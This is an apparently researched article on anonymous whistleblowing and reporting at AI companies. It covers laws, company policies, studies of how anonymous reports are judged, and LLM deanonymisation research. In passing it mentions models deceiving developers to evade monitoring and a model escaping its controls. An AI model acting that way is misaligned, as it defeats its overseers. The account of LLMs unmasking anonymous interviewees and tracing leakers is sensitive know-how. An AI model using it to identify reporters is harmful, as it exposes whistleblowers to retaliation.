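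The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. The engineer therefore has an indirect route to the board, even if Compliance thinks her concern is minor.

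But the law may not cover her. It protects people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's *Labor Code section 1107* lists these incidents. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hubinger, who leads alignment research, would probably qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have. Contractors don't qualify because lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

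AIWI found that OpenAI appears to let all its employees use the anonymous channel for these concerns, which is more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or an annual notice, though the company may provide all three anyway.

The law also forbids companies from punishing covered employees for these reports, and employees who win a case can recover their legal fees. Anonymity can make such a case harder to win. The engineer would have to show that OpenAI punished her because she reported, and to do that she would generally have to show that it knew she had. If her managers only guessed that she was the source, she might struggle to prove that OpenAI knew.

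Retaliation can be hard to prove even when the employer knows who spoke up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denied discriminating against him.

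### Dangers that break no law

The cuts to OpenAI's safety testing that the *Financial Times* reported may have been legal even if they were dangerous. American laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, so an employee who warns of a danger may have no protection unless they can also name a law that the company broke.

Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government agency. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter also complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

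The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has applied a similar standard to government employees for decades. The bill would also cover smaller dangers than California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

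Some risks might not clearly meet either standard. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that protection based on public health might not obviously cover the risks of very persuasive AI systems.

The bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections. But in a letter of 16 September, a coalition including ARI (2026) was still asking the Senate to consider such measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 October, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled and Republican senators had blocked attempts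 to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### Reporting to a regulator in Europe

The engineer could also report to the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. The sender can follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox. They should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office has a separate tool for complaints from the public, who must give their names to use it.

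When the whistleblower tool opened in November 2025, users had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their identities secret. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers, although some member states may be slow to apply it.

The tool is open to more people than the directive protects. According to AIWI's guide, the ban on retaliation applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. The engineer in San Francisco could report anonymously, but probably couldn't rely on the directive if OpenAI found out. A colleague in Ireland with an Irish contract could rely on it. That colleague might even be protected for going to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities had failed to act in time or the danger was imminent.

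### Taking advice first

AIWI recommends talking to a specialist lawyer before raising a serious concern with anyone, including a manager. The lawyer learns the employee's name but has a professional duty to keep it secret. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer might use it to find out whether the shortened test mattered. Doctors and nurses sometimes don't report errors because they are unsure what counts as one, and AI staff may have similar doubts.

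AIWI's advice rests partly on figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three quarters of the whistleblowers who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

These figures suggest that reporting internally first is riskier, but the second one exaggerates the difference because most people start internally. Suppose that 75 of 100 whistleblowers report internally first, 25 go straight to the regulator, and 20 suffer retaliation. If 19 of those 20 reported internally first, the risk is about 25% for people who start inside the company and 4% for those who don't, which is still a sixfold difference. But the two original figures describe different groups, and award winners are people whose information proved useful, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

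One likely reason for any difference is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. If so, an anonymous internal report might be much safer than a named one, but the SEC figures that AIWI cites don't separate the two.

### What the companies promise

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, five of the six companies it was following had not done so, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. After Anthropic published its policy in December, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral still had not published theirs.

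Google might dispute this, because it told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. xAI said in FLI's *Survey Responses* (2025) that its policy was private because it "Only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since someone deciding whether to work there might also want to read the policy.

The Future of Life Institute rated eight companies' whistleblowing systems on a 10-point scale, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The table gives the results for the five American companies. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored between 0 and 0.5 overall.

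| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| How the company investigates reports | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

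Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all received full marks for letting staff exchange messages anonymously with investigators. They scored much lower on what happens after a report arrives. All eight companies assessed scored zero for tracking results, such as how many people report anonymously and how many suffer retaliation.

Even the high scores reflect what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The institute relied partly on a questionnaire, and the answers don't always match other evidence. OpenAI ticked a box saying it broadly protects staff who disclose concerns to outsiders, including journalists, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. That score looks too high, because OpenAI's note on its answer mentioned only government agencies and its 2026 policy treats unauthorised media leaks as misconduct.

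Google DeepMind said in its answers that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff can go to regulators if it misses a deadline. Yet the institute gave Google zero for prompt acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months, presumably because it gave little credit for promises it couldn't find in Google's documents.

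OpenAI said in the same questionnaire that it had no deadlines. It has since added some, so it would probably score better on investigations now, at least for misconduct.

### Why companies object

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. OpenAI also cites national security. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

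The companies haven't opposed every such law. Anthropic criticised the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, but endorsed SB 53. Transformer reported that SB 53 covered fewer workers than the earlier bill and set a higher threshold for what they could disclose.

The objection about trade secrets is strongest when an employee goes to the press, because competitors can read the story. It is weaker for confidential reports to a regulator, and weaker still for reports that stay inside the company. The objection also gives companies little reason to hide their whistleblowing policies, which describe procedures and contain no technical secrets. Even so, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

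### How much staff use the channels

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that no major AI company publishes figures on how well its reporting system works. Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR, and its policy includes a commitment to monitor the system. As of December 2025, it had not committed to publishing the results. In contrast, 54% of the roughly 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

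Even if AI companies published the number of reports they received, that number would be hard to interpret on its own. A company that received no reports in a year might have had no problems, or its staff might not have known about the hotline or trusted it. The share of reports made anonymously would help if readers could also see the total. At Children's National, that share fell while the total rose, which suggests that staff had become more willing to give their names. If the total had fallen too, the same drop could have meant that people who would only report anonymously had stopped reporting.

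Some evidence comes from people who eventually went public. In four of the six named cases AIWI has published, the insider first raised the concern inside the company. In the Transformer article, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers reported that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. But neither source can show how often internal channels work, because an employee whose company fixed the problem had no reason to go public.

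AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. It found that a large share of them didn't know about or didn't understand their company's reporting system. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common this is among AI staff in general. People with a grievance may also be especially willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

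AIWI also quotes anonymous answers from a survey of insiders, again without saying how many people took part. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A hotline that hides the reporter's name should prevent both kinds of punishment, but only if staff believe it works. According to at least one former insider, managers automatically learned when someone attended training on how to report. If so, employees could draw attention to themselves before reporting anything.

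In 2026 AIWI invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a new survey it developed with Coventry University. The survey asks what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they know about. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. AIWI tells respondents that it won't rank companies, so their answers can't help or hurt their employer's standing. This may make them less tempted to skew their answers.

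People can take the survey without naming themselves or their employer, so AIWI has to screen out outsiders in other ways. It recruits through particular routes that give it an initial idea of who is responding, and asks trivial questions that only insiders at these companies should be able to answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the survey. These checks might catch a careless impostor, but a former employee or a well-connected outsider could pass them.

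The checks also seem to contradict AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", because AIWI tells people who ask about verification that it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey. This may be harmless, since the time someone spends on a page reveals little about who they are. But employees who already distrust reporting channels might notice the inconsistency and decide not to answer, and the survey would then miss some of the people whose answers matter most. AIWI has promised a report on the survey, but does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

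## Are anonymous reports believed and acted on?

Whoever receives a report has to decide whether to believe it and how much effort to put into checking it. Suppose the OpenAI engineer reports the shortened safety test to the company anonymously. The recipient would like to know whether she worked on the test, whether her earlier warnings proved right and whether she has a quarrel with the colleagues she accuses. They can learn this only from what she chooses to write, or from her answers if she returns to the hotline and replies to their questions.

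Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, writes that the whistleblowing researchers Near and Miceli predicted in the 1990s that recipients would doubt anonymous reports because they couldn't judge the sender's status, integrity or motives. Young also cites an older objection, that people accused of wrongdoing should be able to confront their accuser. A recipient might therefore hesitate to act even on an anonymous report that seemed plausible.

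### A retracted experiment

One experiment seemed to confirm the prediction, but its results can no longer count as evidence. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) reported on 83 experienced members of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Each member evaluated an allegation that executives had committed financial reporting fraud. The experiment varied whether the allegation was anonymous and whether it threatened the member's own reputation.

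According to the paper, audit committee members found the anonymous allegations less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating them. They did the same with allegations that threatened their reputations. The result was awkward because American law has required the audit committees of listed companies to offer employees an anonymous channel since 2002. Rose's university publicised it under the headline *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010).

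The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to the notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence of their validity when asked. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Rose said he had initiated the retraction himself. The notice doesn't say that Hunton made up these data, but nobody can confirm they are genuine, so the paper can't show that recipients neglect anonymous reports.

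### Less belief, but the same budget

*The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) adapted Hunton and Rose's case for 47 heads of internal audit and 47 of their deputies. People in these positions often investigate hotline reports. Like Hunton and Rose's participants, they found the anonymous report less credible, but they did not assign significantly fewer resources to it. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully.

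Guthrie also varied how embarrassing the allegation was. Some participants read that the wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in financial controls that had already been evaluated, which would reflect badly on the auditors. Others read that the wrongdoers had got around the controls. Participants found the more embarrassing version less credible, possibly because of wishful thinking. *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) reported the same doubts among 79 heads of audit and deputies, yet these participants assigned more resources to the embarrassing allegation.

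Young's experiment was larger, with 301 participants, mostly accounting and compliance professionals. They read messages in which an accountant accused a chief executive of planning to backdate invoices, which would bring forward about $2 million of revenue. The messages varied in whether the accountant gave his name, whether his first message told the full story or half of it, and how he responded when an investigator asked for more. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

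| What the accountant did | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Told the full story, then never replied | 73 | 78 |
| Told the full story, then replied with nothing new | 79 | 78 |
| Told half, then supplied the rest | 74 | 81 |
| Told half, then declined to add more | 72 | 77 |
| Told half, then never replied | 65 | 81 |

On average, the anonymous reports scored about 73 and the named ones 79. Each group had only about 30 people, so chance could explain most of the gaps between individual pairs. The 16-point gap in the last row is harder to attribute to chance. Participants apparently forgave an accountant for ignoring a question only if the accountant was named.

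Participants could also assign up to $100,000 to an investigation, and they assigned about $60,000 whether or not they knew the accountant's name. As Young points out, they may have expected an anonymous report to be harder to investigate. If so, the same budget would pay for a less thorough investigation.

These experiments suggest that professionals doubt anonymous reports somewhat more but are still willing to investigate them. However, the money was imaginary, and the participants knew that researchers would see their decisions. An AI company official who had personally approved a shortened safety test might spend less on an investigation if the budget were real.

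### What company hotlines record

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) uses organisations' own records to show what happened to real reports. It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses, so it benefits if readers think anonymous reports are valuable. Its customers also aren't a random sample of employers, and it excluded those with fewer than ten reports.

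At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators found the allegation at least partly correct in 34% of the anonymous reports and 50% of the named ones. The gap has hardly changed in recent years.

One possible reason for the gap is that anonymous reporters have weaker evidence. Someone who only suspects wrongdoing may not want to risk their name on it. People also report some subjects anonymously more often than others, and some subjects are harder to prove. About 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, compared with 40% of those about discrimination. Investigators substantiated 74% of the privacy reports and 32% of the discrimination reports.

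That difference alone could produce a gap as large as the one NAVEX found. For example, investigators might receive 100 privacy reports and 100 discrimination reports, and substantiate 74% of the privacy reports and 32% of the discrimination reports, whether named or anonymous. The named reports would include 92 about privacy and 60 about discrimination, and investigators would substantiate 57% of them. The anonymous reports would include eight about privacy and 40 about discrimination, and investigators would substantiate 39% of them. The gap would be 18 points even though anonymity did not affect the outcome of any report.

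Substantiation rates also vary by channel. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports, yet investigators substantiated more of the web reports (39% compared with 33%). If anonymity were the main reason reports go unsubstantiated, one would expect the opposite. Investigators substantiated 60% of reports made through other routes, mostly in person, and only 3% of those were anonymous. But people who report in person can also show documents and answer questions on the spot, so the higher rate may not be due to their giving their names.

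Poor follow-up by reporters could also explain why investigators substantiate fewer anonymous reports. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after sending their report. Investigators may close some of the other cases because the reporter never answered a simple question, such as which of two meetings they meant.

NAVEX's figures may understate this problem, because they exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 40 for lack of information and substantiates 20. Its substantiation rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%, although it confirmed only 20% of the reports. If it also receives 100 named reports, closes 10 for lack of information and substantiates 45, its rate for those is 50%, close to the 45% it confirmed.

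Investigators may also put less effort into anonymous reports. The hotline data can't rule this out, but anonymous cases took slightly longer to close than named ones, and investigators who dismissed reports without a proper look would probably have closed them sooner. This is weak evidence of effort, because investigators could equally have left the cases open and done little.

Companies also judge for themselves whether a report is substantiated, and their judgement can depend on what investigators think of the reporter. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports to American companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. According to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), managers substantiated second-hand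 reports nearly twice as often because they thought these reporters wanted to help and had checked the information first. Managers who know nothing about an anonymous reporter may assume a worse motive.

Substantiation rates also vary widely between organisations. In NAVEX's data, a tenth of organisations substantiated no more than 8% of reports, and another tenth substantiated at least 83%. Employees' honesty is unlikely to vary that much, so much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of reports organisations receive and how they investigate and classify them.

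A company could test whether investigators treat anonymous reports unfairly. With the reporters' permission, a clerk could remove the names from a random half of its named reports and relay questions and answers between investigators and reporters. If investigators substantiated fewer of the reports without names, weaker evidence or a different choice of subject could not explain the difference, because the names were removed at random.

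### Do internal reports help companies?

Even if investigators reject many reports, the rest may let a company fix problems before they become expensive. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used NAVEX data to study nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and those they did face were smaller. If more reports simply meant more problems, we would expect these companies to face more fines and lawsuits.

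Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports an association between heavier use of internal whistleblowing systems and less litigation. Companies that used their systems one standard deviation more had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements.

The reports didn't necessarily cause the improvement. A company with good managers may encourage staff to speak up and also give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch controlled for some differences between companies, but they couldn't fully measure how well a company is run. Their main results also concern the total number of reports, not just anonymous ones, and most reports were about matters like discrimination and harassment. An AI company can't assume that reports about its models would have the same benefit.

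Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a low number of hotline reports as good news. In an article on NAVEX's website, the two researchers say the leaders of many companies aimed to receive no reports at all.

### More reports or more reliable ones?

Suppose employees have 100 concerns, of which 30 are real problems and 70 are mistakes. Through a channel that requires names, they report 10% of the real problems and 1% of the mistaken ones. Through an anonymous channel, they report 40% and 10%. These rates are invented for comparison.

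| | Named channel | Anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of real problems | 3 | 12 |
| Mistaken reports | 0.7 | 7 |
| Total reports | 3.7 | 19 |
| Chance that a report is right | 81% | 63% |

The anonymous channel brings in four times as many real problems, but each report is less likely to be right. Which is better depends on how much it costs to investigate a report and how much the company gains by finding a real problem. Let C be that cost, including any harm to people who face a mistaken accusation, and let B be that gain. If the company investigates everything and always finds the truth, the named channel is worth 3B − 3.7C and the anonymous one 12B − 19C. The anonymous channel is better when

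9B > 15.3C

or when B is more than 1.7 times C. If an investigation costs $50,000, a real problem has to be worth at least $85,000 to catch. When B is between about 1.2 and 1.7 times C, the named channel is better, and below that neither is worth running.

Real problems may be much rarer than this. If only five of the 100 concerns are real and the reporting rates stay the same, a named report has a 34% chance of being right and an anonymous one has a 17% chance. The anonymous channel is then better only if catching a problem is worth more than about 6.7 times the cost of an investigation. A company might put that high a value on catching a failure that could let a dangerous model escape its controls, but not on catching padded expense claims.

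Named reports can also be more useful when investigators are scarce. If a company has 30 real problems but can investigate only three reports, it will find an average of 2.4 problems from named reports and 1.9 from anonymous ones. If it can investigate five, it will find an average of 3.2 from anonymous reports, while named reports never reveal more than three.

These results assume that recipients investigate anonymous reports as readily as named ones. Even if they investigate every named report, the anonymous channel still finds more real problems as long as they investigate more than a quarter of the anonymous ones. But some recipients may investigate only reports with at least a 70% chance of being right. They would investigate all the named reports (81%) and none of the anonymous ones (63%), so the company would miss all 12 correct anonymous reports.

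Recipients seem to respond less when more reports are false. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory game between an employer who could break the rules, an employee who could report it and a prosecutor who could investigate. In one version, filing any report protected the employee from dismissal. Employees were then more willing to report real misconduct, but some also made false claims. Prosecutors responded less to reports, and employers did not break the rules less often, although the researchers had predicted they would.

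In another version, employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. They made far fewer false claims, and employers broke the rules less often. But the game protected employees from dismissal without making them anonymous. Employees generally have to give their names for a report to protect their jobs, so an anonymous channel should attract fewer false claims made for that purpose. It could attract other false claims, because anonymous reporters have less to lose if they are wrong.

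Some reports take more work to check than others. If an investigator can check a claim against the test logs in an afternoon, it is worth checking even if it is probably wrong. An anonymous claim that executives don't take safety seriously would require many interviews and might never be settled, so the investigator has more reason to want to know who made it.

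## Can anonymous experts and insiders still be identified?

An investigator who receives the OpenAI engineer's anonymous report will ask which safety test she means, when it ended and how she knows. Her answers would make the report easier to believe and check, but they could also help her employer identify her. She has to guess how likely that is before she writes anything.

### When people half trust the promise

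The model from the first section assumed that a speaker who hides her name is certain it will stay hidden. If she thinks there is a probability q that it will come out, she expects only q times the usual penalty, λ, and her report becomes

r = (b + qλn)/(1 + qλ)

Suppose a researcher believes the risk (b) is 20%, the expected answer (n) is 5% and λ is 2.

| Chance of exposure, as the researcher sees it | Risk the researcher reports |
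|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 17.5% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

A 25% chance of exposure is enough to bring back half of the understatement. The formula uses the researcher's own estimate of q, which may be wrong, so people who don't trust a secure survey will still give guarded answers. An insecure survey can get frank answers until somebody exposes the respondents, and people may then distrust the next survey too, even if someone else runs it.

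In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had recently taken part in machine-learning conferences, some of which publish reviews without the reviewers' names. About a third of reviewers feared that readers could identify them from a published review, and senior people were no less afraid than junior ones.

Most reviewers (80%) said that publication made no difference to how critical they were, while 12% said they became more critical and 6% less. But among those most afraid of being identified, 26% said they became less critical and 17% more. This fits the model, but fear of being identified may not have caused the difference. Many of those who explained why they had changed their criticism wanted to avoid public arguments with authors, which can happen even when the reviewer is anonymous.

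### Details that persuade can also expose

Suppose 40 people on the engineer's team knew that the test had ended early. If her report shows that she works in the San Francisco office, where half the team works, 20 possible authors remain. If it also shows that she is senior, and a quarter of those 20 are, five remain. If it describes a meeting that only one of those five attended, that person must be the author. The report can reveal these facts indirectly. For example, a remark about what a director said at lunch can show where she was.

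The fewer people who know a detail, the more it helps identify whoever reported it. If all 40 people knew the test's name and date, including them might lead an investigator straight to the logs while barely helping OpenAI identify the author. A private conversation between three people is harder to check and leaves very few suspects. Staying anonymous is hardest when a company has told only a handful of people about a serious problem, because almost any convincing account of it must come from one of them.

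An employer may also act on a suspicion without narrowing the list to one person. Suppose five people could have written the report, and only the engineer had already complained to a manager about the test. If OpenAI thinks that someone who complained is six times as likely to have written it as each of the other four, it will put the chance that she wrote it at 60% (6 ÷ 10). Many whistleblowers raise a problem inside the company first, so they could easily come under suspicion this way. So could a colleague who complained openly but didn't write the report.

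Companies can use AI to look for suspected leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 report by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When a news article reveals internal information, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

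Knowing who had access to a document doesn't establish who talked to a reporter. If 300 employees could open it, nearly all of the suspects would be innocent, but if only four could, the list might be enough to start asking questions.

AIWI sees the tool as a way to deter disclosures as well as trace them. It could deter employees without finding a source, because those who have heard of it may raise their estimate of q. But nine months later, Mills found more than two dozen sources for her report on unreleased models, so the news did not silence everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody knows how many others would have talked to her if they had felt safer. The news may also have made her sources leave out more details.

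### Matching anonymous text to names

Even without access to a company's Slack messages, outsiders can search what people have published under their own names. Identifying someone from an anonymous text used to take a skilled investigator hours. In 2026, several research groups showed that language models with web search can sometimes do it in minutes, for a few dollars or less.

Some of this research used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. The company's AI interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they used AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details from the transcripts. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an LLM to try to identify the 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and found the publications that six of them were describing. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identified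 the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities to those authors. The model assigned very high confidence to a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project seemed to still be under review.

The interviewer's follow-up questions made some of these scientists easier to identify, because each answer narrowed down which projects they could be describing. An investigator who questions an anonymous employee through a hotline could do the same by accident.

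Being identified could have hurt the interviewees, some of whom had criticised colleagues or said they lacked confidence in their technical skills. In the interviews with the general workforce, the AI had told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A participant who remembered the AI's reassurance better than the consent form would have underestimated the risk of being identified.

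Other researchers got similar results from the same interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six matches among the scientists, though they may not be the same six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists and judged that their system had got nine right. It also named two people whose academic profiles partly contradicted the transcripts. Only Anthropic could confirm who the interviewees were, so all of these counts depend on the researchers' own checks.

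Lermen and colleagues could measure errors better with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed the details that directly identified these users. The system correctly named 226 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. People who link an account to their real name aren't trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be much lower for people who are.

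Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same for other users. If they are right, the system would be much less reliable against careful people. For example, if it correctly identified careful users only a tenth as often, it would name 67 out of 1,000 correctly and 74 wrongly, so just over half of its identifications would be wrong.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later extended the search to all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they knew the right answers. The best models identified 47 to 48% of these. The people behind the artificial interviews had all answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had web pages about their work, which may explain much of the gap between 48% and 3.4%. The researchers may also have missed some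 real interviewees because they couldn't verify their identities.

The best models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Across six of the model set-ups, 18 to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89 to 97% of those marked as high confidence. Someone who wanted to expose people could therefore ignore the weaker guesses. Even after the researchers masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, 85% were still identified by at least one model.

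A technical text can help narrow down who wrote it even if it contains no personal details. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that a model given a short scientific text and five possible authors typically reduced the list to about two, whether the true author was junior or senior. The shortened list included the true author 52 to 54% of the time. Picking two of the five at random would include the true author 40% of the time, so the model did only moderately better than chance.

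For a survey like AI Impacts', these results suggest that written comments are more likely than numerical answers to identify respondents. Thousands of researchers might put the chance of extinction at 5%, but a comment that mentions moving from a particular physics laboratory to a particular AI company may fit only one of them. Answers to simple background questions can also identify people, so Rao and colleagues removed some detail about respondents' jobs and career stage before publishing their data.

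An AI company employee has less to fear from these public searches if the facts in the report have never appeared online. The employer is a greater threat, since it has meeting invitations, access records and examples of everyone's writing.

### When a conference exposed its reviewers

Software bugs can also reveal the names of anonymous people. Many AI conferences handle their papers and reviews through the website OpenReview. On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who recommend which papers to accept). According to ICLR, OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but someone had already collected the names for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's papers. The next morning, the organisers found that one person had posted comments on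 600 papers, naming the papers' reviewers.

People outside the review process harassed and threatened reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and it reported in its retrospective that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. This is direct evidence that exposure changed the pressure on reviewers, but ICLR didn't say how many gave in.

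The organisers responded by restoring every review and score to its state before authors and reviewers began their discussions, and assigned new area chairs. This undid any score changes that reviewers had made under pressure, but also those they had made because an author had answered their criticism well. Such changes are common. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that reviewers had raised 30% of scores during the previous year's conference. ICLR said that the new area chairs' decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

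The bug did less damage where reviewers had already finished. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its own process as very minor, because nearly all its reviews were final by then. A reviewer who is identified after finishing a review can't soften it, but may write the next one more cautiously.

Reviewers did not obviously stay away from the following year's conference. By early November 2026, ICLR 2027 had collected 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers, more than twice as many papers as the year before. But ICLR limited authors to one submission each unless an eligible person agreed to review in return, so many people may have reviewed because they wanted to submit papers. The average number of reviews per paper fell from about 3.9 to 3.1, but the organisers had asked area chairs to obtain only three.

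It is harder to tell whether reviewers became less frank. ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, which makes it difficult to compare the severity of ratings before and after the change. Arbuzov and colleagues also measured how much reviewers of the same paper disagreed, relative to the differences between papers. This measure rose by 0.30 after the exposure, about as much as in the two preceding years (0.28 and 0.33). However, reviewers could all have become a little kinder without changing this measure much.

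The leaked data covered less than half of the papers, so ICLR could run a better test by using its own records to compare the later behavior of reviewers whose names had circulated with that of reviewers whose names hadn't. If the exposed reviewers declined more invitations or wrote gentler reviews, and the two groups had behaved alike before the leak, the exposure would be the likely reason.

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) notes that, after the leak, some people on social media favoured making review fully open. In Rao and colleagues' survey, completed before the leak, 61 respondents suggested naming reviewers, or at least those who broke the rules. ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025), published as the conference began recruiting for 2026, instead promised not to tolerate harassment or misuse of information.

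### An anonymous forum for economists

Economists had a similar shock in 2023. Economics Job Market Rumors is a forum where people trade news about academic jobs, almost always anonymously. It gave each person a four-character username that changed with each discussion. The site's administrator was so confident in this system that he offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

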